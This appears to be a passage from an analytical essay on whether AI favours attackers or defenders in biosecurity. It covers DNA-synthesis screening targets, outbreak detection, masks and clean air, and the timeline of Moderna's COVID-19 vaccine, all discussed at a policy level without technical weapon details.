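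*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would both screen and recognise dangerous sequences. The remaining gap matters more if malicious buyers can tell which suppliers are lax, so the targets also include keeping buyers unsure which ones are.

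### Finding a weakness doesn't remove it

Gronvall describes screening as one measure among many. It doesn't cover every way of obtaining a dangerous pathogen, and it does nothing about natural outbreaks. The other defences come into use once people start to fall ill, and the comparison with software no longer holds at that point.

Mozilla can remove a flaw it finds in Firefox by changing the program, but when biologists find out how a virus enters human cells, everyone's cells stay the same. The discovery protects people only after it leads to a remedy, such as a vaccine, and they receive it. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, defenders eventually won by fixing nearly all of them. That outcome isn't guaranteed in biology, because researchers can learn of a weakness years before they have a remedy.

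Giving defenders a head start is also harder in biology. Anthropic could restrict who used Mythos Preview, but many biological AI tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries. Of those it examined closely and classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Even a head start of a few months would be of limited use to a company that needs a year to make a vaccine.

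A contagious disease also spreads without further help from whoever released it, so a single failure of screening or laboratory security can harm people far away. In a cyberattack, an intruder who breaks into one company usually has to do more work to break into the next, although self-spreading malware is an exception.

However, contagion helps defenders in one way, because a person who doesn't catch a disease can't pass it on. Protecting some people therefore lowers the risk for everyone else, and can end an epidemic even if others remain unprotected. A software patch does little for companies that haven't installed it.

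### Earlier warning

The sooner officials notice an outbreak, the fewer people they have to treat or trace. If infections double every week, one case becomes about 1,000 in ten weeks but only about 250 in eight. Officials who noticed the outbreak two weeks earlier would therefore have a quarter as many infections to deal with.

AI can help search millions of genetic sequences from sewage or patients' samples for unexpected ones, and look for unusual patterns in hospital records. But it can analyse only what people collect, so someone has to take the samples, get them to a laboratory and run the equipment. Officials then have to decide whether a warning is serious enough to act on.

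The early months of COVID-19 showed that much can go wrong before analysis begins. In February 2020 the United States had trouble finding cases because its public health agency had distributed faulty test kits, which faster software would not have fixed. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring systems and treats infrastructure, financing and governance as part of the remedy. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) is more critical and describes the American system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

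Better detection would be useful whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate, so governments don't need to settle how much AI helps attackers before paying for it. But a monitoring network is hard to sustain because it has to run every day for years, mostly detecting nothing unusual.

### Masks and clean air

Unlike vaccines, respirators, ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs can work against a disease that nobody has identified yet. Governments can buy respirators and improve buildings before an outbreak, which makes these measures the closest physical equivalent to fixing a software flaw before attackers exploit it. They offer little protection against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

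Masks and cleaner air don't have to block all transmission to shrink an outbreak. As an invented example, suppose that each infected person would infect three others, that masks halve transmission, and that cleaner air cuts what remains by 40%. Each infection would then lead to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, new ones, and the outbreak would shrink. Either measure alone would leave that number above one, so the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly.

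AI contributes less here than at any other stage. It could help engineers decide where to put filters, or help factories plan production, but people still have to make, install and maintain the equipment. The worldwide mask shortage in early 2020 came from a lack of stocks and factory capacity, not a lack of designs. The effect of cleaner air on infections across a whole city is also uncertain, because people meet in many places besides the few buildings that might be improved.

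### Two days out of 342

AI's largest contribution to biological defence is probably in designing vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues describe protein models that researchers used during the pandemic to predict how the virus would change and speed up work on vaccines. Experiments confirmed that a later model had produced more stable versions of a bird flu protein, and stability is useful in a vaccine ingredient. Another system designed proteins that attached to their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. In another project, 97% of the AI-designed antimicrobial molecules were active in experiments.

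These are real advances, but design was already the fastest part of making a vaccine. The American company Moderna's first COVID-19 vaccine reached these stages in 2020:

| Stage | Days after the virus's genetic sequence became public |
|---|---|
| Final design of the vaccine | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| Large trial begins | 198 |
| First results on whether it works | 310 |
| US authorisation | 342 |

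If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, the vaccine would have arrived on day 340. The large trial enrolled about 30,000 people, and researchers then had to wait until enough of them caught the disease to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. The first analysis covered 95 infections, 90 of them in the placebo group. AI can help choose a better candidate or find suitable trial sites, but showing that a new vaccine works in people still requires testing it on people.

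Supplying the vaccines took even longer. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and many places lacked the staff and refrigeration to deliver the doses that arrived.

Existing drugs can reach patients faster than new ones. Britain's RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors could use immediately, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. The same trial found that hydroxychloroquine, which many people had promoted, didn't help patients in hospital. In a future pandemic, AI may suggest many more candidates, which would make large trials more necessary to find out which ones work.

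An international plan aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Even that would often be too slow without other measures. If officials notice an outbreak at 100 infections and the number doubles every week, there will be about two million infections by day 100. If masks, cleaner air and other precautions slow the doubling to every 20 days, there will be about 3,200. Slower spread would also give factories more time to make doses.

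AI could help most before an outbreak, by designing vaccines against whole families of viruses. Companies could then test and manufacture the vaccines in advance. The remaining difficulty would be that no company can count on selling a vaccine for a disease that may never appear. Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

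### Does biology favour the attacker?

People who think biology favours attack can point to the time and cost of these defences. An attacker would need to start only one contagious outbreak, while defenders might have to make billions of doses. Some theoretical work on the offence–defence balance also suggested that biology may favour attack. If governments improved their defences more slowly than AI removed the obstacles to making a pathogen, attackers would gain a further advantage.

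*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would lower barriers for less skilled people and states. The survey is good evidence of concern, but the 70% figure combines present and predicted risk and doesn't measure the size of either. Forecasters also expected novices using AI in the 2025 laboratory trial to achieve far more than they did.

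*Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports one specialist's warning of a "'Mythos' moment" for biology, meaning a sudden jump in ability like the one that preceded Project Glasswing. The comparison is worrying mainly because some biological defences would take longer to deploy. Companies could start patching within weeks of Mythos Preview. Suppliers could update their screening after a similar jump in biology, but new vaccines would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

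Researchers have already used AI to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and Chan and colleagues report that 16 of them worked. That shows how quickly the design of living things is advancing. Such viruses don't infect people, and doctors have used natural ones to treat infections. When Chan and colleagues wrote their review, no published study had experimentally confirmed a new human pathogen designed by AI.

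In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologists Katelyn Jetelina and Claire Dillavou stress that although AI helps people acquire knowledge faster, growing and handling dangerous pathogens will remain physical work for the foreseeable future. They also point to a trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads. Ebola can kill up to 90% of those it infects but spreads only through close contact, while measles is extremely contagious and kills far fewer. Jetelina and Dillavou accept that this trade-off is not absolute, since some past diseases both spread easily and killed a large share of their victims. The trade-off therefore suggests that making a worse virus is hard, but does not show that it is impossible.

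They also list benefits well beyond defence against weapons, including faster diagnosis, earlier warning of disease and cheaper healthcare. These could save many lives every year, whether or not anyone attempts an attack, and are a strong reason not to restrict biological AI more than necessary. But they don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. A better cancer test won't stop an epidemic, and a society could benefit greatly from medical AI while becoming more vulnerable to a rare catastrophe.

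The two positions partly concern different stages. Before an attack, physical work hinders the attacker, and evidence from novices suggests it was still a large obstacle in 2025. Once a contagious disease is spreading, the physical work falls to defenders, who must produce and deliver protection faster than people infect one another. Biology probably favours the attacker at that stage. How much that matters depends on how many people could start an outbreak, and AI's effect is least certain there, particularly for people with laboratory training.

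AI therefore makes the slow defences more urgent but does not speed most of them up much. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue for "deterrence by resilience", in which an attack becomes less attractive because the country can detect it, respond and recover. This might deter a government with a clear aim, though probably not someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible. Stocks of respirators, cleaner air in buildings and spare vaccine factories would still limit the damage from such an attack, provided governments had paid for them years before.
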